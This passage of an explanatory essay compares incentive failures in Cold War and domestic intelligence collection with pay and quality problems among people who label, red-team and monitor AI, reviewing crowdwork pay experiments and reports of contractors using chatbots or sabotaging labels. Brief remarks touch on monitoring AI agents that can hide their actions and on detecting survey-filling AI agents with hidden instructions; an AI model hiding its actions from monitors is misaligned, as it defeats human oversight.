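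Their best evidence is the burdensome steps the Soviet side took. It called up reservists, ended many exemptions from the draft, stopped lending soldiers for the harvest, and put missile submarines on shorter notice. It also placed air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert in November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Governments don't usually withhold soldiers from the harvest for propaganda, especially when they keep many of the other steps secret.

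The historian Simon Miles disputes how dangerous this was. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles used archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and found that its intelligence services watched Able Archer fairly calmly. Miles also found that RYAN was nowhere near operational in late 1983, and if that is right, it can't have brought the world to the edge of war.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Fischer also thought that fears of war at the time were exaggerated, since the superpowers were not facing each other in any crisis likely to escalate. And residencies could have been sending in observations from 1981 while the system for combining them was still unfinished. The board described one part of that system, a computer model meant to compare Soviet and American strength and to warn when the Soviet position had become so weak that a preemptive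 attack might be justified. The case for a crisis in November 1983 looks weaker after Miles's work, but there is still good evidence of general Soviet anxiety in the early 1980s.

It is much less clear that false reports caused the anxiety. Andropov announced the threat in May 1981, six months before the residencies received their first requirements, so the belief came before the reports. Fischer gives other reasons for the anxiety, including a KGB estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, and American naval and air operations near Soviet territory that deliberately tested its warning systems. Memories of the German invasion in 1941 made these more frightening. Reports that officers tailored to the Center's fears may have sustained those fears or stopped anyone from talking the leadership out of them. That is still a serious failure for a warning system, whose purpose is to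 tell leaders something they don't already believe. But the record doesn't show that tailored reports nearly started a war.

The board's conclusions aren't fully independent of Gordievsky's either, because it cites him as one of its sources. When the same claim appears in a memoir, a CIA study and a White House report, all three versions may come from one witness.

### Invented reports and recruited agents

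Cold War services also bought reports from people who made them up. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, émigré groups and freelance dealers in cities such as Vienna sold Western governments a steady supply of supposed secrets from behind the Iron Curtain. CIA officers called these operations paper mills. Buyers couldn't visit a Soviet factory to check whether it made tanks, and they were desperate for any information. A dealer could sell the same made-up report to several services, and each might then take the others' reports as confirmation.

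This is close to a pure case of paying for items that the buyer can't check, and sellers responded by fabricating reports. Money explains why the mills produced so much, but it doesn't fully explain what they chose to invent, because some sellers also had political motives. An émigré group that hoped to return home had reason to make the Soviet threat look large and its own network look indispensable.

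According to critics inside and outside the CIA, an officer's chances of promotion depended heavily on how many foreign agents he or she recruited. Reuel Marc Gerecht, a former CIA officer, made the complaint in *The Atlantic* in 1998 under the name Edward Shirley, describing colleagues who wrote up unimportant contacts as valuable recruits. An officer rewarded this way has little reason to ask whether a new agent is genuine, because the recruit counts immediately and any doubts may surface after the officer has changed posts twice.

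In 1987, a Cuban intelligence officer named Florentino Aspillaga defected and told the CIA that almost all of its agents in Cuba were really working for the Cuban government. The CIA's practice of rewarding officers for the number of agents they recruited plausibly contributed, because a double agent is an unusually easy recruit and an officer rewarded this way may be easier to fool. But Cuban intelligence was skilled and would have tried to plant agents on the CIA however it promoted people, and even careful officers get fooled. Without a comparison between officers under different rules, the Cuban case can't show how much the counting of recruits contributed.

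### The case against blaming the collectors

Scholars of intelligence have mostly traced disasters to causes other than collectors' incentives. The classic study, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), found that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack in 1941, scattered among a much larger number that pointed elsewhere. The right signs were obvious only afterwards, when everyone knew which ones to look for. Richard Betts went further in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), arguing that in the best-known failures, the people who gathered the information seldom made the crucial mistakes. Analysts sometimes made them, and the leaders who read the analysis made them most often.

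Fischer says the same about the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin had detailed and timely warnings from many sources, but he assumed that Hitler would not open a second front while at war with Britain, or would at least issue an ultimatum first. The spies' warnings were correct, so paying the spies more or auditing them more carefully would not have helped.

The American response to the war scare is another example, though it involved no quota. In estimates issued in May and August 1984, US intelligence analysts stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. Evidence to the contrary was already available, including secret Soviet speeches and orders to KGB residencies to watch for war preparations. In June, the officer responsible for warning summarized many of these facts in a memo that reached President Reagan. The President's Foreign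 Intelligence Advisory Board found that the analysts had defended a strong conclusion by explaining away whatever didn't fit it.

The board recommended that analysts lay out each major interpretation, estimate how likely it was, and then ask how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put the chance that the Soviet fear was genuine at only 20%. If dismissing a genuine fear would do 100 units of harm and treating propaganda as fear would do 5, the expected harm is 20 from dismissing the fear and 4 from taking it seriously. A government could therefore reasonably act on the less likely interpretation. Policymakers would not see that they had this choice if analysts gave them only a single confident conclusion.

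All this limits what collectors' incentives can explain. A principal determined to believe something can ignore excellent data, and an AI developer under pressure to release a model could do the same with a red-team report. Correcting the incentives in red-teamers' pay would then change very little.

But the two kinds of failure are connected. If irrelevant signs hid the relevant ones at Pearl Harbor, then a reporting system that rewards volume makes that problem worse by adding irrelevant signs. Wohlstetter didn't blame the noise on pay, but she does explain why noise can do damage even when each extra report seems harmless. False alarms also make people more likely to discount the next alarm.

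Analysts, like collectors, have careers to protect. In March 1941, Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, gave Stalin a summary of German plans to attack and concluded that reports of an inevitable war that spring were probably disinformation. Golikov's predecessors had been arrested and shot. He may have sincerely believed his conclusion, but it was also by far the safest one to reach. The warnings from the field were sound, but Golikov, who interpreted them, was under pressure to agree with Stalin. His equivalent at an AI developer would be the manager who condenses a thousand findings into one page for the executives.

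### Which parts carry over to AI data

The intelligence cases give good support to a modest claim. Where headquarters counted output and had no working measure of quality, it got many reports of little use. When it asked only for threats, it got more of them, and in the Portland team's case analysts used the results less. When it made clear what it expected to hear, as the Center did with RYAN, at least some officers supplied it. These effects appeared in two countries with very different politics, in offices handling everything from angry posts about ICE to signs of nuclear war. The cases can't show how large the effects were, because each also involved poor training, slow review or a frightened leadership. They are also a biased sample, because investigators go where something has gone wrong, so offices that used quotas without trouble are likely to be missing.

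Some of what went wrong in intelligence has no close parallel in AI data. The Cuban service was trying to deceive the CIA, and American forces near the Soviet border were trying to confuse Soviet radar operators. A labeler comparing two answers about tax law doesn't normally face an opponent who planted one to mislead them. Labelers themselves may cheat, but they mostly want to be paid, and that motive is easier to deal with than a government's intent to deceive. The parallel is somewhat closer for a person monitoring an AI agent that can hide what it does.

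Secrecy also made the problem harder for intelligence services than it needs to be for AI developers. An officer who filed a report often never learned what became of it, and the reader often couldn't know where it came from. Two services could buy the same invented report without finding out. An AI developer can record who produced each label, show the same item to five people, and tell them the next day how they did. It can also rerun a reported attack on a copy of the model within minutes, whereas an intelligence service couldn't rerun a conversation to check a report of it. Developers keep secrets from their collectors, and the data companies in between keep some from the developers, but most of this secrecy is a business decision that they could change.

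The events that collectors were looking for were also rare. No American first strike ever came, so the KGB never learned whether lit windows would have predicted one. The fusion centers were looking for terrorist plots, and a single center might see none in a decade. With so few real cases, officers can't learn from their mistakes and managers can't score them on results, so the obvious thing to reward is the number of reports. Preference labels are at the other extreme, because a developer collects them by the thousand and can see within weeks whether a model trained on them has improved. Red-teaming is in between. Many attacks are common and easy to repeat, but the most serious faults may turn up once or never. People who monitor AI systems for rare, catastrophic actions are in nearly the same position as the officers in London, so the lessons of RYAN apply to them more than to anyone else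 in the industry.

The comparison with spies probably makes the problem look harder than it is for most labeling work. The Center could not have tested whether paying residencies by the report or by the hour gave better warning, because the test would have required several nuclear attacks. A company that buys labels can compare the two ways of paying in an afternoon, using items whose answers it already knows.

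## What do experiments show about pay and the quality of crowd work?

Researchers have run comparisons like this since at least 2009, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters offer small sums for small tasks and workers choose which to take. A requester can refuse to pay for poor work, and a refusal lowers the worker's approval rating, which other requesters use to screen workers. Because researchers can randomly assign workers to different forms of pay and give them tasks with known answers, they can separate the effect of pay from the effects of poor training and slow review, which nobody could do with the fusion centers.

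### Does higher pay buy better work?

An influential early experiment suggested that higher pay doesn't improve the quality of crowd work. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts of Yahoo Research paid people to put jumbled photographs from traffic cameras back in order. The cameras took a picture every two seconds, so the task was hard when traffic was slow, according to The Penn Gazette's *The "Dark Matter" of Social Interaction*. People who were paid more sorted more sets of photographs, but no more accurately.

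In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) find this unsurprising because workers got a fixed sum for each task. Whatever the rate, someone who does the minimum and moves on earns more than someone who lingers. (The Penn Gazette also mentions a bonus for accuracy, but Yin and colleagues describe the pay as independent of performance.) Mason and Watts also offered a psychological explanation. When asked what the task should have paid, workers tended to name more than they had received, and those who had received more named higher sums. The better-paid workers apparently didn't feel better paid, so they had no extra reason to try hard.

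Ho, Suri and colleagues got a different result in an experiment with 1,000 workers (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015). They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and offered workers $0.50 to proofread it. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they would get another $1 however many mistakes they found. These workers caught an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those who got only the $0.50. In another task, workers judged whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical, and again they did better for $1.50 than for $0.50.

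Ho and colleagues let each worker do the task only once, so nobody could respond to better pay by doing more of it. Mason and Watts let people continue, and they did more work when they were paid more. This difference probably matters for data companies, because most labelers also have another item waiting, so a higher rate per item may mainly lead them to label more items.

Ho and colleagues suggest that workers don't know how good their work must be to avoid rejection, and take more care when they have more to lose. To test this, they told half of the proofreaders that finding a single mistake would guarantee payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it, a drop about as large as the gain from tripling the pay. But fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation, because the figures imply that tripling the pay also led workers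 with the guarantee to find about 1.5 more mistakes. Some of them may not have believed the guarantee, or they may have felt that a generous requester deserved better work. If labelers respond in the same way, their beliefs about who gets dropped from a project could affect their care as much as their hourly rate does.

In *You Get What You Pay For*, Robertson and Yoon tested different ways of paying the Mechanical Turk workers whom legal scholars recruit for surveys and experiments. They found that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially affected performance.

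Requesters can also try to motivate people by telling them what the work is for. Jakob Rogstadius and colleagues varied pay and purpose in a 2011 experiment. Higher pay again got more work without improving it, but workers did better when the researchers presented the task as a way of helping others. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired about 2,500 people to label medical images and told some of them that they were marking tumor cells to help medical researchers. This made people more likely to take part, but it didn't clearly improve their accuracy. Workers who heard that their labels would be thrown away did worse. Telling workers the purpose costs requesters almost nothing, but the two experiments had different results on whether it improves quality.

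### When do accuracy bonuses work?

If a fixed sum per item rewards people for moving on quickly, the obvious remedy is to pay extra for accuracy. Early tests of this gave mixed results. Ho and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Harris in which workers judged the relevance of résumés better, and spent longer on them, when their pay depended on performance. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on a content analysis task, in which workers classify the content of some material. Most schemes had weak effects. The exceptions combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. With 14 schemes, one or two could look good by luck. If none had worked and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least two passing a standard 5% significance test.

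The bonuses in Shaw's experiment may have been too small. Ho and colleagues point out that Shaw's team offered three cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. Ho's team tried several amounts in their own proofreading task, where workers earned the bonus by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. A bonus of five cents made little or no difference. Across bonuses from zero to $1, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found.

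A $1 bonus for accuracy improved the work as much as an unconditional extra dollar, and it cost less because not everyone earned it. Workers offered the accuracy bonus received $0.97 on average, and those given the unconditional dollar received $1.50. Each additional mistake they found therefore cost the requester about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional dollar. On the picture pairs, the accuracy bonus produced better work than any other form of pay that Ho and colleagues tried.

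The wording of the target affected how many mistakes workers found. Some workers could earn the bonus by finding 25% of the mistakes others found, and some by finding five. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the two targets were almost the same, but workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more. By subtraction, workers with the target of five found about 0.8 fewer than those offered no bonus, though a gap that small could be chance. The workers with the target of five didn't stop reading early, since they found mistakes as far down the page as the others did. Perhaps they searched less carefully once five seemed enough. Anyone who sets a fixed quota runs the same risk.

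Above a certain size, a larger bonus seems to add little. Yin and colleagues asked workers to click buttons quickly or to find five differences between two pictures. They offered a base of one cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents, with about 100 workers at each level. The size of the bonus made no measurable difference. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show whether a bonus is better than none.

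Each worker did two tasks in a row, and changing the bonus between them did affect the quality of the work. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, workers did worse on the second task. Their scores on the pictures dropped by 0.62 differences out of five, relative to those of workers whose bonus was 4 cents from the start. A data company that cuts its rates mid-project could therefore get worse work than if it had paid the lower rate all along.

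Ho and colleagues found that even a large accuracy bonus of $1 did not significantly improve transcription of handwriting or of short recordings by speakers with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus already got about 95% of the handwritten words right, which left little room to improve. They got only 75% right on the recordings, but the bonus didn't help there because some workers couldn't make out the words.

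Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. In transcription, people who took longer were not noticeably more accurate. The researchers therefore recommend running a small trial at a flat rate before offering any bonus, to see whether slower workers do better. Slower workers may be more skilled or more conscientious, so the test is imperfect, but it is cheap. The recommendation is consistent with Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's older review of 74 papers, which found that performance pay in laboratory experiments helped mostly where effort improved results.

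Even on a suitable task, bonuses don't improve everyone's work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites evidence that money improves the work of moderately engaged people but makes little difference to those who are already very engaged or not engaged at all. The difficulty of the items also matters. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016), Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu asked workers to label emotions in text and tried several plain-English descriptions of how they could earn more. In what they call preliminary results, one description, based on a peer-prediction rule, led to better work on difficult items, but the wording made no difference on easy ones.

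### Clear instructions

People can try hard and still fail because they don't know what the principal wants. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) asked 307 people to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. A third received a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Another third received specific rules, including that ramps must have a handrail and that a doorstep of up to two centimeters is acceptable. The rest received an incomplete version of the rules. Half of the participants could also earn £3 on top of their £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

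The full rules improved accuracy much more than the bonus did. People with the full rules got 85.6% of the photographs right, compared with 74.9% for those with the vague standard and 76.8% for those with the incomplete rules. The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%. It also made people take 27% longer over each photograph, while people with the full rules took 15% longer than those with the vague standard. A requester that pays by the hour would get far more accuracy for its money from the full rules, although writing them also takes work.

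The bonus was large enough to be worth pursuing. Improving from 75% to 85% accuracy would have raised a participant's chance of earning it from 53% to 82%, which was worth about 88 pence on a job that took less than five minutes. But the bonus made a significant difference only to people who had the full rules, and they were also the only ones who were more accurate when they took longer. Clear rules seem to have allowed effort to improve accuracy, because a bonus can make people look harder at a ramp but can't tell them that it needs a handrail.

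Laux and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the comparison. They used the full rules to decide which answers were correct, so only the group that saw those rules knew the criteria, and the others had to guess. Someone who judged that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail may have been careful and sensible and still been marked wrong. Part of the gap of almost 11 points therefore reflects whether people knew the researchers' definition rather than how well they worked. This may not matter to a developer that wants labelers to apply a fixed definition, for example of personal data. But if the developer wants to know which answer people find more helpful, detailed rules could lead labelers to repeat the developer's own opinion.

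### Does paying for volume cause haste?

Unlike these experiments, *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared piece rates with hourly pay. It used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search for planets around distant stars. A star looks slightly dimmer when a planet passes in front of it. Workers examined graphs of stars' brightness over about 35 days and drew a box around each dip that might be a planet. The researchers had planted simulated dips in some of the graphs, so they knew many of the correct answers.

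The researchers paid workers by the minute, by the graph or by the mark (each box drawn). Pay never depended on accuracy. In a pilot, they set the rates so that someone who worked like the volunteers would earn $4.80 an hour under every scheme. Workers paid by the graph sped up and earned $8.06 an hour. Those paid by the mark drew more boxes and earned $10.99, and some made more than $30. The researchers then lowered both rates to bring earnings closer together and ran the main experiment with 356 new workers.

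| Form of pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Planted dips found | Cost per graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the minute | 34.7 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 4.6¢ |
| By the graph | 21.4 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 3.3¢ |
| By the mark | 28.0 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 3.7¢ |

Paying workers per graph made them rush. They spent 38% less time on each graph than workers paid by the minute, found fewer of the planted dips, and made more false marks for each correct one. They did especially badly on the hardest graphs, where they missed more dips than volunteers or workers paid per mark.

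But the damage was modest. People paid per graph worked 1.6 times as fast and found 45% of the planted dips instead of 50%, whereas the hasty labeler in the earlier example worked four times as fast as the careful one and made three times as many mistakes. Because each graph also cost less, paying per graph yielded about 27% more planted dips per dollar than paying by the minute. The piece rate might suit an astronomer who plans to have several people check every graph, but probably not one who most wants the faint dips that are easy to miss.

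Paying workers per mark encouraged the most false alarms. Workers paid this way drew 41% more boxes than those paid by the minute, yet found slightly fewer of the planted dips. They weren't necessarily cheating. Mao and colleagues suggest that people looking at an ambiguous graph may unconsciously "see" more dips when they are paid for each one. This is the most worrying result for principals considering paying monitors per flag, because drawing a box on a graph is a lot like flagging a suspicious conversation.

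These figures may understate the effect of an unrestricted piece rate, because Mao and colleagues made workers spend at least five seconds on each graph, allowed no more than eight marks, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Workers also had reason to fear that their work would be rejected. Some quit early because they weren't sure their work was good enough, which suggests they didn't care only about money. Workers paid by the minute were inactive for about 15% of the time, compared with about 10% under the other schemes.

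Evidence from outside crowd work is more favorable to piece rates. Mao and colleagues cite Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. When Safelite switched from hourly wages to pay per windshield, productivity rose by 44% and workers earned more. But the company also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work, and a badly fitted windshield is much easier to notice than a careless preference label.

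Quotas can also work well. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) mentions an experiment by Mason and Watts in which a quota that paid workers only after they had finished a whole bundle got better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Workers had to find words hidden in a jumble of letters. Because a computer can check whether a word is really there, they could not fill the quota with junk, as DHS officials could with useless reports.

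### From spelling mistakes to preference labels

Most of these tasks had answers that the researchers could check. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* warns that this limits what the findings mean for work without objective criteria, and that warning applies to most preference labels. An accuracy bonus requires a way to score answers, and without a ground truth the easiest way is to measure agreement with other people. Ho and colleagues did this when they paid proofreaders a bonus for matching what other workers had found. This was safe because whether a word is misspelled doesn't depend on who checks it. But if raters tend to favor the longer of two answers, a bonus for agreement would reward that bias.

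Comparing two AI answers also involves several different tasks. Checking whether a legal answer cites a real case is like proofreading. People who spend longer on it will probably catch more errors, so a bonus might help. Deciding which reply would comfort a grieving person may be more like transcribing a heavy accent, because some people can't do it well however long they spend. For that task, choosing the right raters may matter more than how the company pays them. A developer could test this by giving some raters more time and checking whether their choices come closer to those of a panel it trusts.

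The experiments were also short. The photographs of entrances took less than five minutes on average, the picture pairs about nine, and the search for planets at most an hour. People who work for a data company for 29 hours a week have time to get tired and to learn which shortcuts reviewers miss. Careful workers also have time to notice that they earn less than hasty ones, and to leave. Experiments this short can't measure any of this, so they may make piece rates look safer than they are. On the other hand, a lawyer paid $400 an hour has more to lose by being careless than a stranger working for 50 cents.

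## How do people paid to train today's AI cut corners?

In September 2026, Cox reported in the technology outlet 404 Media that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors, who remained anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the fastest way to get removed from a project. A contractor who admitted using AI shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor had wanted "a little boost" and did not enjoy the job.

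The documents include instructions for the reviewers who check other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the tools are unreliable. Instead they look for an overall pattern, which can include repetitive wording, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. They also must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy makes it very hard for an honest contractor to answer an accusation.

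Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training.

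Four anonymous people and a few documents are enough to show that these things happen and that the companies know about them, but not how common they are. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but some of OpenAI's projects have more than ten thousand people, so even a hundred dismissals could amount to less than 1%. Counting dismissals also misses everyone who was never caught, and may include some people who did nothing wrong.

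### Spam and time pressure in work for Google

In 2025, the business magazine Inc. published similar findings about Scale AI, a data company that was training Google's models. Scale was supposed to staff a program called "Bulba Experts" with authorities in relevant fields. According to Futurism's summary of Inc.'s findings, internal documents show that contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents' definition of spam included gibberish, incorrect information and text generated with GPT. Scale disputed the story and told Inc. that it had safeguards to remove spam before any data reached a customer. Both accounts could be true, because a record of what contributors submitted doesn't show what Google received.

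Scale also banned some workers by mistake. Company files it had left open to the public included lists of these workers and of workers it suspected of cheating, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

Other contractors who worked on Google's AI complained about speed. In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed workers at two of Google's suppliers, Appen and Accenture. Some earned as little as $14 an hour to check answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* said they did this at "breakneck speeds". Workers in the CWA's survey also complained about short time estimates, which suggests that the problem outlasted Bard.

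*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes the pressures at another supplier, GlobalLogic, which employed about 1,400 raters for Google. Generalists started at $16 an hour. The company laid off hundreds of people in early 2025, and at least one team heard that its workload would go up. Content moderators had to maintain 97% accuracy while the company discouraged them from asking each other too many questions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, employed the raters and was responsible for their working conditions. Several of Fraizer's sources were union organizers in a dispute with the company, so they had reason to emphasize its faults.

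When there is no ground truth, a 97% accuracy target probably means 97% agreement with whoever checks the work. A moderator who agrees with the checker 95% of the time would miss that target in about three out of four batches of 100 items, and so has a strong reason to side with the checker.

### How many crowd workers use AI?

Researchers have measured AI use mainly among people who take surveys or write short texts on crowd-work platforms. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first estimate, based on Mechanical Turk workers who were paid $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) soon repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers.

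Two later studies compared platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave people a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven platforms for AI agents that fill in whole surveys by themselves. The rate of AI-agent responses was lowest on Prolific and highest on Mechanical Turk.

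| Study | Platform | People | Method | Suspected AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 44 | Text classifier | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific | 168 | Text classifier | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | Prolific | 50 | Copying and pasting, self-reports | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 49 | Copying and pasting, self-reports | 84% |
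| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Prolific | 200 | Five tests for AI agents | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Mechanical Turk | 100 | Five tests for AI agents | 41% |

The lower figures for Prolific in later years don't show that its workers stopped using AI. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so workers are more tempted to use AI for it than for a question about their own opinions. The detection methods also catch different behavior.

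For the 2023 studies, the researchers trained a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT wrote. In the first study it sorted 99% of test summaries correctly, while GPTZero detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that five workers had typed their whole summary without pasting. The classifier labeled all five summaries as human, but a classifier that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still get all five right about a third of the time. The Prolific study offers better support for the classifier, which flagged 55% of summaries by people who had copied text and 9% of the others, without using any data on copying.

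Survey answers from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 provide another way to test a detector, because almost anything it flags in them is a false alarm. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) applied detection methods to answers from seven surveys, some from before the release and some from after. The methods flagged a significantly higher share of answers in the newer surveys.

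Asking workers whether they used AI is less reliable. In a second experiment on Prolific, with 720 workers in nine groups, Veselovsky and colleagues compared what workers admitted with what the classifier found. In the group with no restrictions, the classifier estimated AI use at 27.6%, but only 15.8% of workers admitted it. When the researchers explicitly asked another group not to use AI, the estimate fell only slightly, to 24.0%, while admissions fell to 3.0%. The request may have discouraged workers from admitting AI use more than from using it. The estimate was lower, at 15.9%, in a group that received a direct request and saw the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy.

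Records of copying and pasting are harder to fake than a yes-or-no answer, but people who aren't using AI copy and paste too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some of their answers almost certainly came from AI, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but someone may also copy a word to look it up. Xu and Malkin therefore used stricter criteria. They flagged people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in outside text, people who had pasted at least once for every open question, and people who admitted using AI. They had no ground truth to test these criteria against. Their 8% for Prolific is also based on only four people out of 50, so the true rate could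 plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also gave their survey to 211 people in person and watched them take it, which provided a rough ground truth. Their tests included hidden instructions that only a program would read and checks for typing patterns that people don't produce. Of the people they watched, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, and the 6% who did on Prolific was not significantly higher. The tests are good at finding AI agents but may miss a person who asks a chatbot for help with a few answers.

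Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, question the evidence that AI is a substantial problem in surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in Prolific's test of its own AI checker, the checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of 124 completed by people. Prolific has an interest in such results, but the low rate that Zhang's team found on the platform supports its case on agents. The case is much weaker for Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

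None of these figures measures how often people use AI to produce preference labels. Someone who clicks on answer A or B leaves no text for a classifier to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem about multiple-choice labels in general. Some projects try to prevent annotators from using AI. Scale AI and Translated, the two vendors that supplied the public preference labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), both took measures to do so. This shows that the buyers were worried, but not whether the measures worked.

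### The pressures workers describe, and the missing link to pay

In the CWA's survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The CWA also describes unpaid training time, unclear evaluation and loss of access to work. Conditions are harsher in Kenya. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that labelers there often earn only a few dollars a day and are managed largely by opaque algorithms. Many also have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which make their complaints harder for outsiders to check. Bianet describes even experts earning $150 an hour as expendable.

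These pressures could lead to different shortcuts. A labeler with too little time may skim the answers, and one without the right training may ask a chatbot what a good answer looks like. If the scoring is unclear, copying whatever the last reviewer liked may seem safest. The threat of sudden job loss could make people more careful or less. Fraizer writes that GlobalLogic's raters sometimes learned they had been laid off only when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. Some people will work more carefully if they fear losing their job, as the proofreaders in Ho's experiment did when they thought they might not be paid. But people who expect to lose the job however well they do it have little reason to protect their reputation.

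The CWA argues that bad working conditions make AI less safe. It may well be right, but so far this is mostly conjecture. A survey of working conditions, like the CWA's, can show that people feel rushed, but not that those who feel rushed do worse work.

There is even less evidence that the form of pay is responsible. GlobalLogic paid its raters by the hour, so they can't have been responding to a simple piece rate, although a time limit can make hourly pay work in a similar way. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for the five-minute survey and required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms, but the suspected rate of AI use was still ten times as high on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. Something other than the payment for the task must explain most of that gap, perhaps how carefully each platform checks identities or which workers have stayed on it. A longer survey on Prolific with double the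 pay produced one suspected case instead of four, a difference too small to mean much.

The form of pay may still matter. People on both platforms received a fixed sum per survey, and none of the four studies in the table compared that with hourly pay. A piece rate did make people hurry in the planet-hunting experiment, but that was in 2013, before workers could hand the job to a chatbot. A data company could test the effect fairly cheaply by randomly assigning contractors to different forms of pay and logging their pasting.

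### Four problems that need different remedies

Haste, AI use, account fraud and sabotage have different causes, though companies may treat them all as poor-quality work. A hasty labeler is doing the job, but too quickly. If the company caused the hurry, longer time limits and paid training should help. Dismissing people won't help much if their replacements face the same time limits.

People who use AI may not be in a hurry. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who look for suspiciously fast work may catch more hasty people than AI users. Checking quality may not catch AI users either. In the Prolific experiments, the summaries the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the original's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones. The summaries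 attributed to AI also resembled each other more. If labelers consult the same model, their answers will tend to agree, which undermines any payment based on agreement.

Companies object to labelers using AI because they paid for a person's judgment and got a model's, which they could have had more cheaply by asking the model. But a labeler who reads both answers, chooses one and uses a chatbot only to correct the grammar of the explanation has still supplied a human judgment. A company could allow this and forbid other uses, as long as it explained the difference. Blocking copy and paste is a cruder solution. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy.

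Strict enforcement also hurts honest people. Suppose 5% of the contractors on a project of 10,000 use AI, and a test catches all of them but wrongly flags 2.4% of the rest, the same rate as among the people Zhang's team tested in person. The test would flag 500 contractors who used AI and 228 who didn't, so nearly a third of the people dismissed would have done nothing wrong. Companies that automatically dismiss everyone they flag need a better test or an appeals process.

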